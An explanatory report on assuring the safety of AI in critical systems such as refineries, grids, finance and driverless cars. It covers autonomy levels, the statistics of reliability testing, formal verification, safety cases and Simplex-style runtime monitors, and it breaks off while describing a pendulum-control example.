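# AI in critical systems: safety assurance and oversight in finance, energy, transport, robotics and autonomous vehicles

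## Where is AI used in critical systems, and what does it mean for them to be safe?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps run power grids, refineries, banks, vehicles and industrial robots. Usually this AI is machine learning software, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer writing out each rule. Some of these systems produce forecasts for people to read, while others act directly, such as by opening a valve or submitting a bid, and a mistake can hurt someone or interrupt a service that many people rely on. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that the risks of such a system are acceptable. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, veto, override or stop it.

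At an oil refinery in Kawasaki, Japan, an AI system's output directly controls physical equipment. The system has continuously run the refinery's atmospheric distillation unit since January 2024, according to ENEOS (2024), the oil company that operates the refinery and developed the system with the Tokyo firm Preferred Networks. The unit heats crude oil and separates it by boiling point into products such as naphtha and diesel. It has as many as 930 sensors, and the AI tracks 24 key operating factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time. When the refinery switches to a crude that boils differently, temperatures and flows begin to drift, and the AI has to adjust the valves before the products go out of specification. This used to require operators with years of experience. ENEOS reports that the AI keeps the unit steadier and more efficient than manual operation did, though the company is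 judging its own product. A wrong valve setting might only produce a batch of off-grade fuel, but a worse error could start a fire because the unit is full of hot, flammable liquid.

### Safety, reliability and security

The refinery is part of critical infrastructure, the systems and services whose failure would seriously harm a society. A 2022 European Union directive names 11 such sectors, which *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists as energy, transport, banking, finance, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. The computers and controllers that work the refinery's valves are also operational technology, which is computing that monitors and drives physical equipment. A bank's trading computers are IT rather than operational technology, but they are also part of critical infrastructure, and the harm when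 they fail is mostly financial.

Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Reliability is the ability to keep doing the job, and security is protection against people who want to interfere with the system. These goals can conflict. A distillation unit that shuts down at every odd sensor reading may be safe but too unreliable to produce much fuel. If operators widen the limits that trigger a shutdown, the unit becomes more reliable but somewhat less safe. Safety can also conflict with security. If the camera on a face-recognition door fails during a fire, unlocking the door lets people escape but could also let intruders in.

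In safety engineering, a hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as an overheating column at the refinery. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, such as an automatic trip that cuts the heat above a set temperature. A thick steel wall also makes the plant safer, but it doesn't count as functional safety because it isn't a control or protection system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

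Two more terms are especially important for AI, because a model can perform well in conditions that resemble its training data and badly in others. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. In driving, where the phrase comes from, these include roads, weather and speeds; for a refinery they would include types of crude and rates of throughput. The fallback is the safe state or simpler controller to which the system switches when the AI fails or leaves those conditions. ENEOS's announcement does not describe an operational design domain or a fallback for Kawasaki. Human operators would be the obvious fallback, but ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives a declining number of experienced operators as a reason for building the system. A fallback that depends on their skill could become weaker as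 automation spreads.

### Four levels of autonomy

What a faulty model can do depends heavily on what stands between its output and the equipment. The safety consultancy Adelard sorted AI systems on this basis for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) has four levels:

- **Information.** The system supplies data or insight, and the operator decides what it means.
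- **Advice.** The system suggests an action, which takes effect only if a person accepts it.
- **Limited control.** The system acts by itself within a narrow scope, such as one actuator or one setting up to a fixed limit. An operator can intervene or veto.
- **Full autonomy.** The system plans complex sequences of actions that affect several interdependent systems, probably with little supervision.

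The main divide is between advice and limited control, because from limited control upward the AI acts without waiting for a person. The table places current uses from four sectors on this scale. Some uses fit their level only loosely, and Adelard itself expects some systems to span more than one level.

| Level | Finance | Energy | Transport | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Charts of a firm's data | Solar forecasts in Britain's grid control room | Pedestrian warnings to a driver | Drone images of transmission towers |
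| Advice | Agents that support staff decisions | Maintenance priorities at utilities | Route suggestions to a driver | Repair suggestions from inspection data |
| Limited control | Agents that act within preset rules | Valve control at Kawasaki | Automatic emergency braking | Arms that choose their own grip in a fenced cell |
| Full autonomy | Agents with broad autonomy, at very few firms | No clear example | Driverless taxis | Farm robots that plan their own routes |

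Drones are a good example of systems that straddle providing information and controlling equipment. Sharma and Pursiainen describe flying, floating and crawling machines that inspect towers, pipelines, offshore wind farms and undersea equipment. A drone's pictures give a tower's owner information, but if the drone steers itself around obstacles and gusts of wind, the AI also controls a heavy object in the air.

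The Kawasaki case also doesn't quite fit. Its AI moves thirteen valves together, while Adelard's example has a single actuator. But engineers know exactly which valves the AI can move, so limited control is the nearest level.

Under limited control, a safety team can list the ways an output could be wrong: too high, too low, a false alarm or a missed one. It will still struggle to predict when these errors will occur, and small amounts of sensor noise may make the output fluctuate. Adelard thinks a team probably couldn't even make that list for a fully autonomous system. A monitor could then react only once the system had entered an unsafe state, because nobody would know how to recognise a dangerous plan in advance. Adelard, writing about nuclear sites, where tolerance for surprises is unusually low, recommends first working out assurance methods for the levels up to limited control. Unless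 there is significant progress, it expects full autonomy to stay confined to uses where safety is not at stake or where something external, such as walls around a robot, limits the machine. Driverless taxis on public streets already go well beyond those uses.

AI at lower levels can still cause harm. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* describes Quartz Solar, a forecasting tool that the national grid operator uses in its control room. The tool predicts how much power Britain's solar panels will produce, and staff use the prediction to decide how much other capacity to hold in reserve. NESO estimates that this saves about £30 million a year. According to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025), the tool's non-profit developer, Open Climate Fix, says it has halved forecasting errors. The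 AI switches nothing on or off, so safety depends on the staff's judgement and the reserve margin they keep. If the tool predicted far too much solar power and staff believed it, they would hold too little in reserve.

Owners of batteries and renewable plants in Australia's National Electricity Market submit bids to sell power and can revise them through the day. Software now makes the vast majority of those revisions, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026). The software typically reads market data that refreshes every five minutes and sets a price or quantity with little or no human involvement. The market operator then uses the bids to instruct batteries when to charge or discharge, so the software's financial decisions affect the physical flow of electricity. Average battery discharge rose to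 359 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026 from 98 a year earlier, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Australia’s battery storage fleet triples daily load-shifting as 4.4GW comes online*.

It is unclear how much of this bidding uses AI. The AER defines automated bidding as an algorithm that follows preset rules, which need not involve any learning, and in March 2026 it was still asking the industry about the use of AI in bidding. RenewEconomy's *It’s been a bad few months for battery bidding algorithms*, an opinion piece in favour of the software, describes programs that estimate when electricity will be most valuable and adapt in real time, within limits set by the battery's owner. Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) likewise describes the software as executing a human trader's strategy. Fluence sells such software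 and was arguing against a proposal to label automated bids, so it had a reason to stress the trader's role. The AER sees a higher risk where bids go straight to the market operator and the owner has no chance to check or adjust them. That owner lacks the veto that is part of Adelard's idea of limited control.

### How much control AI has today

Finance has the best recent numbers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey that the central bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Of 196 firms, 86% use AI, against 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, although the regulators warn that the three surveys covered different firms and had different scopes. A longer questionnaire, which 105 firms completed, asked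 about AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks in several steps towards a goal. Firms could report more than one kind of use:

| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy (a human must approve certain actions) | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

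Two per cent of 105 firms is about two. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive jobs such as executing trades or initiating payments. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a *Financial Times* report, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades alone.

Worldwide, the financial industry also uses AI mainly for internal work. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, four of the industry's five most common uses are back-office functions, led by process automation, which 79% of respondents had at least begun to pilot. But *The Mills Review* from the FCA finds that firms are moving from systems that recommend to systems that act, and warns that this shifts the risk from harm inside one firm towards harm across the financial system.

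Electric utilities seem to be at a similar point. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that they use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. Wider use is limited because results are uneven and some outputs can't be audited afterwards. In Britain, the solar forecasts are already in daily use, but NESO is still designing the architecture for its project to optimise balancing across the whole grid.

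AI is therefore used much more often for prediction and advice than for direct control, at least where these uses have been counted. But the number of firms using AI is a poor guide to danger. A hundred banks that use AI to draft internal summaries may pose less risk of physical harm than one distillation unit controlled by AI.

### Why some systems are hard to stop

The natural response to a misbehaving AI is to switch it off, and for a robot arm that usually works. Cutting the power engages the brakes, which hold the arm still indefinitely. Engineers call a design fail-safe if losing the controller leaves the system in a harmless state.

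An aircraft in flight has no safe state it can shut down into. It must be flown until it lands, so its controls must be fail-operational, meaning able to keep working after a fault. A driverless car can stop within seconds, but stopping in a tunnel or on a railway crossing creates a new hazard. Refineries can also shut down, but only slowly, and restarting them brings other dangers.

*Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note from the US standards institute NIST, gives examples of how different machines can be protected. In its examples, autonomous robots and vehicles have predictable fail-safe controllers, and AI optimisation systems "degrade gracefully", which means that their performance falls gradually under bad conditions while human supervisors receive an alert.

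A power grid needs that second kind of protection because supply has to match demand from moment to moment. Switching off a faulty controller does not stop customers from drawing power, and disconnecting an overloaded line pushes its current onto neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that failures in electricity and communications also tend to spread to the infrastructure that depends on them. Some balancing has to happen within milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to react. For this they accept automation with no person in the loop, provided that the design itself assures safety.

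Stopping a trading program leaves its past decisions in force, even though an exchange can halt trading almost at once and a bank can disable a single program. The bank still owns the shares the program bought and owes the payments it promised, and it cannot sell or hedge during a halt. Similarly, if an Australian battery's bidding software crashes, its last bid may stay in the market at a price that no longer makes sense until someone notices and changes it.

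## Why can AI not be checked the way other safety-critical software is?

The people who approve a system that is hard to stop need good reasons beforehand to think it will rarely fail. For ordinary software, most of those reasons come from the way engineers build it. They write down the requirements, turn them into a design and then into code, and test the code against the requirements, with each step referring back to the one before it.

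An automatic trip on a refinery column might be required to cut the heat if the temperature stays above 380°C for two seconds. A design document assigns this function to one module, a few lines of code carry it out, and engineers test it with inputs of 379 and 381 degrees. A reviewer can trace any line of code back to the requirement and forward to a test. If a test fails, an engineer can find the fault, fix it and argue that the fix affects nothing else.

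The amount of rigour depends on the safety integrity level (SIL). The international standard IEC 61508 defines four SILs, each of which limits how often a safety function may fail. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows fewer than one per 100 million hours. For a function that acts only when needed, like the refinery trip, the limits run from one failure in 10 demands at SIL 1 to one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

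The standard sets a numerical target for the safety function but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share of it, as Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) point out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. Instead it recommends development methods, and Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases where anyone has adequately demonstrated the number to assessors. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* adds that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Confidence in conventional software therefore rests largely on a disciplined process. Learned models undermine that process, so confidence in them depends more on testing, which was never sufficient on its own.

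### Where a learned model breaks the chain

Suppose a carmaker trains a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images. A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on thousands or even billions of numbers, which training adjusts. During testing, the network misses a woman holding a large umbrella at dusk. The engineers add umbrella pictures to the training data and retrain it.

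AI is hard to check partly because its requirements can't be fully specified. Engineers can require software to detect pedestrians, but nobody can write a rule that decides, for every possible grid of pixels, whether it shows a person. Adelard notes that anyone who could write such a rule probably wouldn't need AI. In practice the training data serves as the specification, and it may not match what the designers intended. If the data contains few umbrellas, for example, the specification has a gap that no document shows. Without a complete specification, engineers also can't list every failure. They might reasonably disagree, for instance, about whether the detector should report a person pictured on a billboard.

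Operating conditions are also hard to write down. The range of a single parameter, such as speed, can be obvious, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) explains that interactions between parameters can be almost impossible to define beforehand, for example when they depend on the weather. The detector might cope with dusk, rain and umbrellas separately but not together. The paper proposes deriving the operational design domain from recorded data. Each recorded condition contributes a score that decreases with distance from that condition, the scores combine into a number between 0 and 1, and a new condition counts as inside the domain if its number is above a threshold. This boundary is precise, but it mainly shows which conditions the data covers, so engineers must still find out whether the detector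 works in them.

Engineers also cannot trace intent through to behaviour. The program that runs the network is ordinary code, and Adelard accepts that existing tools can prove it free of run-time errors, such as crashes. But the umbrella mistake comes from the trained numbers, which no engineer chose or can match to a requirement. In principle the failures are systematic, meaning they follow from the design rather than from chance. Since nobody can say precisely which images will trigger them, Adelard finds it more practical to treat them as random.

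Testing is useful only if engineers can reason from the cases they tried to the ones they didn't. A high-temperature shutdown that works at 381 and 400 degrees will work at 390, because the same comparison in the code covers all three. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes should hold 30. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that software in general lacks the continuity that justifies this inference about bridges, so AI didn't create the problem. But engineers can often see where conventional software's behaviour changes by reading the code, which they can't do with a neural network. A pedestrian detector might find a woman at 20 metres and at 30 but miss her at 25, and no test suite can include every possible image.

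In conventional software, a repair might change a few lines, and engineers would test those and rerun a standard set of older tests. Retraining a detector can teach it to find a person it missed, but it can also change the output on any image, including those the detector used to get right. For example, it might start mistaking some wheelchair users for parked bicycles. Adelard therefore expects each change to require repeating all the tests, and usually the whole training process too. It considers removing every error effectively impossible.

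Littlewood and Strigini similarly warned that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make any critical software. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright on how to count tests after a fix. Keeping both the failure and the earlier successes on the record, and assuming that the fix changed nothing, is more conservative than restarting the count from zero, even though restarting may seem cautious.

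A detector can get worse even if nobody changes it. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, and when the difference grows over time, engineers call it drift. For example, people may start riding new kinds of scooter, or the camera lens may get scratched. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a past record supports a numerical prediction only if future inputs have an identical distribution, not just a similar one. They describe software with a maintenance mode that a special combination of inputs switches on. The software may have no failures on record because that combination never came up, but it will occasionally fail at a new site where the combination occasionally occurs. In another case, developers assured assessors that their program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped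 working properly.

Some models also continue to learn during operation. Adelard thinks assuring these models is probably infeasible in most cases, because someone would have to show that every possible change in their behaviour is safe.

### The arithmetic of testing

Another approach is to ignore what is inside the network, run it for a long time and count the failures. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in any given hour, independently of the other hours. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is almost exactly e^(−*pn*). To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need a run long enough that a system with rate *p* would get through it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20, which is about 3, so

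*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The table applies the 95% rule to the SILs for continuous operation and to a common requirement for airliners. The hours for the SILs are Ladkin and Littlewood's figures.

| Target | Failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed | Years for a single copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
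| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |
| Catastrophic failure in an airliner | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 |

Littlewood and Strigini note that even if a system meets the airliner target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Running more copies at once shortens the wait, but a hundred copies would still need 340 years to reach the SIL 4 total, compared with about four months for SIL 1.

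The United States had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, according to federal figures reported in Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (2026). A driverless fleet would have to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is safer than the 2025 rate, and about 294 million for the newer rate, because the required distance grows as human driving gets safer.

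One death during testing raises the required mileage by 58%. The testers now need the chance of seeing at most one death to be 5%, so they solve e^(−*pn*)(1 + *pn*) = 0.05. This gives *pn* ≈ 4.74, or 465 million miles at the 2026 rate. After two deaths, the total is about 617 million miles.

### Why the numbers looked hopeless

Butler and Finelli, working at NASA in 1993, considered a hypothetical flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Testing it until the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

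They also tried two shortcuts. The first was to fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, they estimated that finding the last bug they had to fix to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The second was to test faster than real time, which does help for slow systems. A program that receives one input a day, and that engineers can test at a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 16 months of testing. A flight computer receives ten inputs a second, so engineers can't speed up its testing much. By the same reasoning, an AI model that ranks maintenance jobs once a day is far easier to test than one that reads camera images, as long as engineers have realistic inputs and a quick way to check the answers.

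Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a belief, called the prior, and updates it as evidence arrives. They calculated how confident an observer can be in a system when all they know is that it has run for *t₀* hours without failure. For that observer, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of getting through the next 1,000 is 50%. To have even odds of the system lasting another billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure.

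A stronger prior belief that the system is safe would shorten the test, but that belief has to be justified. A good development process provides only limited support for it. If a method has worked ten times out of ten and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it works next time is 11/12, or about 92%. Building several versions and letting them vote also provides limited help, because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. This is a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent parts fail for a shared reason. For example, two pedestrian detectors might both miss the same person at dusk.

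Both arguments allow that extremely reliable software can exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. But they doubt that anyone could know software is that reliable before it has been used for years.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years, assuming the rate was close to the human one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone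 couldn't show the cars to be safe before they went on sale.

Derek Jones, who works on evidence-based software engineering, called the 400-year calculation "just silly" on a mailing list in December 2025. He said that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. In the same discussion, Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation, rather than judging cars already in mass use. Jones is right that a big fleet makes the mileage achievable, but somebody has to let that fleet onto the road before the evidence exists. Driverless taxis now gather miles in commercial service, and their passengers and other road users bear the risk in the meantime.

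### What researchers have answered since

**Simulation and scenario testing.** Engineers can simulate a rare event, such as a woman with an umbrella crossing the road at dusk, thousands of times with different light and distances. This finds problems quickly, but turning the results into a failure rate requires knowing how often each scenario happens on real roads and how closely failures in the simulator match real ones. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) modelled scenario testing and ordinary mileage and found that neither is always better. Simulation can also match reality poorly. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot for grasping space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation until tests on physical hardware revealed gaps.

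**Conservative Bayesian inference.** Normal Bayesian reasoning needs a complete prior, and with few or no failures to learn from, arbitrary details of that prior can decide the result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the engineers for much less. They only have to state a confidence *θ* that the car already meets some ambitious goal *ε*. The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least reassuring answer. After *n* miles without a death, confidence that the death rate is below *p* is at least

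*θ*e^(−*εn*) / [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)].

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, engineers aim to build a car 100 times safer than a human driver, but they only have to show that it is at least as safe as one. If they start out 90% confident that they have met the goal, 69 million miles of driving are enough for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If they start out 10% confident, they need 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The mileage required therefore depends heavily on how much confidence the engineers can justify before testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that high confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which conventional methods can verify. A detector prone to errors involving umbrellas gives much less reason for high confidence on its own.

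One death raises the required mileage much more here than in the simple calculation. With a starting confidence of 90%, the formula requires about 190 million miles without a death to support a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. After one death, Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at 3.9 billion miles. The worst-case prior assumes that a car that met its goal would be almost perfect, so a single death is strong evidence that it didn't.

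**Near misses and other stand-ins.** Less serious events are more common, so they give statistical answers sooner. To show an injury rate no higher than the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, the 3/*p* rule requires only about 4 million miles without an injury. Near misses should give answers sooner still. But a less serious event can stand in for a more serious one only if their rates rise and fall together. A car with a retrained detector might brake earlier for ordinary pedestrians, and so have fewer near misses, but still fail to detect a rare pedestrian and hit them at full speed. Zhao and colleagues reject safety claims that extrapolate from the trend in disengagements, when a human driver takes over, though they consider the trend useful for planning.

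The records also have to be detailed enough to distinguish between types of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that count a system's failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers, and found that even assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Sorting the failures takes work. If a car brakes and no crash follows, that doesn't prove the braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

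In a staged deployment, an operator starts with a few cars and adds more as safe miles accumulate, which limits the harm if early confidence turns out to be wrong. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes work by Bishop and colleagues, who call this "confidence bootstrapping" and argue that it is inevitable. It seems the most realistic of the four replies because it accepts that the first cars go out without proof of safety. Strigini raises the ethical question of shifting risk between today's road users and future ones. Staging also depends on the miles from one stage still being valid evidence in the next.

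### Why an update or a new city weakens the evidence

Miles driven safely in one place are often much weaker evidence of safety elsewhere than they seem. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver there. The company wants to make the same claim in a second city. If the company is certain that the car will be no less safe there, it needs no further miles. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if it is 80% sure, about 170 million, more than twice as many as in the first city.

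The last figure reflects a weaker starting belief, even though the company has more evidence than it had at first. It entered the first city with 90% confidence that the car met its design goal, but enters the second believing only that things are probably no worse there. Clean miles in the first city can't remove the 20% chance that the second city is harder, and beyond a certain point they increase it, because an extraordinarily good record in one place makes it more likely that the place was unusually easy.

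Seasons have a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an unchanged car in one city, moving from winter to summer. The example assumes that difficult scenarios fall from 14% of the total to 9%, and that the assessor is 90% confident summer is no worse. Although summer appears easier, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones.

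Zhao and colleagues apply the same calculation to software updates, with the old and new versions in place of the two cities. For the retrained pedestrian detector, the engineers would have to justify being, say, 99% sure that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. That would be hard to do without a great deal of new testing, because they know that the detector now finds the woman with the umbrella but not what else changed. A company that updates its cars every few weeks may never collect enough miles on any one version to support a strong claim from mileage alone.

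### What mathematicians can prove about a neural network

Formal verification can avoid some of this counting. It treats the trained network as a fixed mathematical function and proves that the output stays within given limits for every input in a given range, so one proof can cover more cases than any amount of testing could.

The best-known early example involves 45 small neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each had 300 artificial neurons and took five inputs, including the distance to another aircraft and the two aircraft's speeds. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved properties of several of these networks, such as that one would never report the way as clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Exact proofs like these become much harder as networks grow. More recently, Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle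 that follows pipes and cables. Engineers verified the networks that pick out objects in its sonar images, along with parts of the wider control system, but Farrell and colleagues still regard the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

For image networks, engineers usually prove a property called local robustness. They take one photograph of a pedestrian and prove that no small change to the pixels, up to a stated size, will make the detector miss that person. This is useful against camera noise, but it guarantees nothing about a different photograph. If the pedestrian opens an umbrella, the pixels change far more than the proof covers. Nobody can prove that the detector finds every person with an umbrella, because there is no formula for what all such people look like.

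A network that controls valves, as at Kawasaki, is a better candidate for proof. Its sensors produce numbers, and engineers can state limits such as a maximum temperature. But to prove that the column never overheats, they would also need a mathematical model of the column, and the proof would only be as good as that model. Littlewood and Strigini made the same objection to software proofs in general, arguing that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may differ from the real plant.

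## What can a safety argument for an AI component rest on?

Neither testing nor proof can yet show that a complex AI component will rarely fail. Adelard considers it infeasible, with current technology, to make one as reliable as conventional software, so the case for using it has to come largely from the system around it. An operator can make three claims:

- If the AI fails, nothing dangerous happens.
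- The AI's failure could be dangerous, but other parts of the system prevent the harm.
- The AI's failure could be dangerous, but the AI removes a bigger risk than it adds.

Most systems need a mixture. At a refinery, a batch of off-grade fuel may be tolerable, while an overheating column needs separate protection.

To claim that a failure does no harm, engineers need to know everything the AI can output and show that all of it is safe. They usually do this by limiting the output with something that isn't AI, such as conventional software that caps a number or a metal stop that keeps a valve from opening too far. They then don't need to know whether a particular setting is correct. The claim is harder to support when several outputs interact. The AI at Kawasaki moves 13 valves, and if each had only ten positions, there would be ten trillion combinations. The claim can also fail because of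 how people use the output. An AI that summarises a plant's logs has no connection to the shutdown system, but an engineer who believes a wrong summary may leave a fault unrepaired.

To claim that other parts of the system prevent the harm, engineers have to show that something will detect the problem, act in time and bring the system to a safe state. The automatic trip on a refinery column can do this, and so can a human supervisor who notices the error soon enough. The claim fails if the protection reacts too late, if one broken sensor gives false readings to both the AI and the trip, or if stopping is itself dangerous.

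The claim that AI removes more risk than it adds is legally relevant in Britain, where nuclear operators must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable. Supporting it requires evidence about both the risks removed and the risks added, compared with the best alternative that doesn't use AI. Suppose a robot inspects a radioactive room in place of a worker, who would receive one unit of radiation per visit. If the robot gets stuck, workers receive 20 units retrieving it. The robot reduces the total dose only if it gets stuck on fewer than one inspection in 20. Supposed benefits can also depend on failures being independent. Replacing one large vehicle with ten small autonomous ones makes any single crash less serious, but a shared software fault could crash all ten.

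### A small safety case for a battery

A safety case organises claims about a system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence as something that establishes a fact, such as a test result, and an argument as an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Some safety cases also list defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step. The team must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

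Suppose an AI sets the charging rate of a large battery, using electricity prices to decide when to charge. The main claim is that no rate the AI chooses can overheat the battery. The team could divide this into three smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery never receives more than 500 kilowatts | Tests that request higher rates from the charger | A circuit outside the AI enforces the limit, whatever the AI requests | A technician might raise the limit during maintenance |
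| Any rate up to 500 kilowatts is safe while the cooling works | A long charge at 500 kilowatts on a very hot day | Higher rates produce more heat, so this is the worst case | Old cells produce more heat |
| Charging stops if the cells get too hot | Tests of a temperature trip | The trip has its own sensors and cuts the power directly | A hot spot might form between the sensors |

The test at 500 kilowatts also covers 300, because a battery's heating, unlike a neural network's behaviour, changes smoothly with its inputs. Most of the heat is proportional to the cells' electrical resistance and to the square of the current. If ageing raises the resistance by 50%, the same current produces about 50% more heat. Lowering the limit from 500 to about 408 kilowatts returns the heat to its original level, so the team can answer this defeater by measuring the resistance every year and adjusting the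 limit. The hot spot is harder to rule out. More sensors would help, but the team would probably have to accept some remaining risk.

The trip must also be separate from the AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) is a case study of AI that estimates how much charge a car battery holds. If the trip relied on such an estimate to detect dangerous charging, an AI error could also disable the protection against it. A trip based on a direct temperature measurement avoids this problem.

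None of the claims in the table depends on the AI choosing well, so the argument would still hold if the supplier replaced the network. This avoids one of the problems that Lee and colleagues see in safety cases for AI, which is that a supplier may update a model outside its owner's control. But as Adelard observes about such limits, the argument would hold equally well for a random number generator. The operator therefore also has to show that the AI does the job better than a simple timer.

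The safety case also covers only one battery. If 10,000 home batteries ran the same software and all began charging at 5 kilowatts at the same time, demand on the grid would suddenly rise by 50 megawatts, even though every battery stayed within its limits.

### How a monitor takes over from the AI

A fixed limit is enough if the same outputs are always safe. But the safe range can change during operation. A steering angle that is fine at 10 kilometres per hour, for example, could roll a car over at 100. In such cases, engineers can add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the AI during operation and can block or replace its output. The standard design is the Simplex architecture, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha. It combines a high-performance controller, a simple backup controller and a monitor that switches control between them. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled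 Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the purpose is to limit the AI's authority rather than to verify the AI itself.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a pendulum that a motorised arm balances upright, rather like a broom on someone's hand. A small neural network normally controls the motor, in a loop that works as follows:

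1. Conventional software reads the angles of the pendulum and the arm and calculates how fast each is changing.
2. It sends these four numbers to the network, which returns a motor voltage. The network has no direct connection to the motor.
3. Every two milliseconds, the monitor uses the same four numbers to calculate an instability index. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of a region from which the backup should be able to recover.
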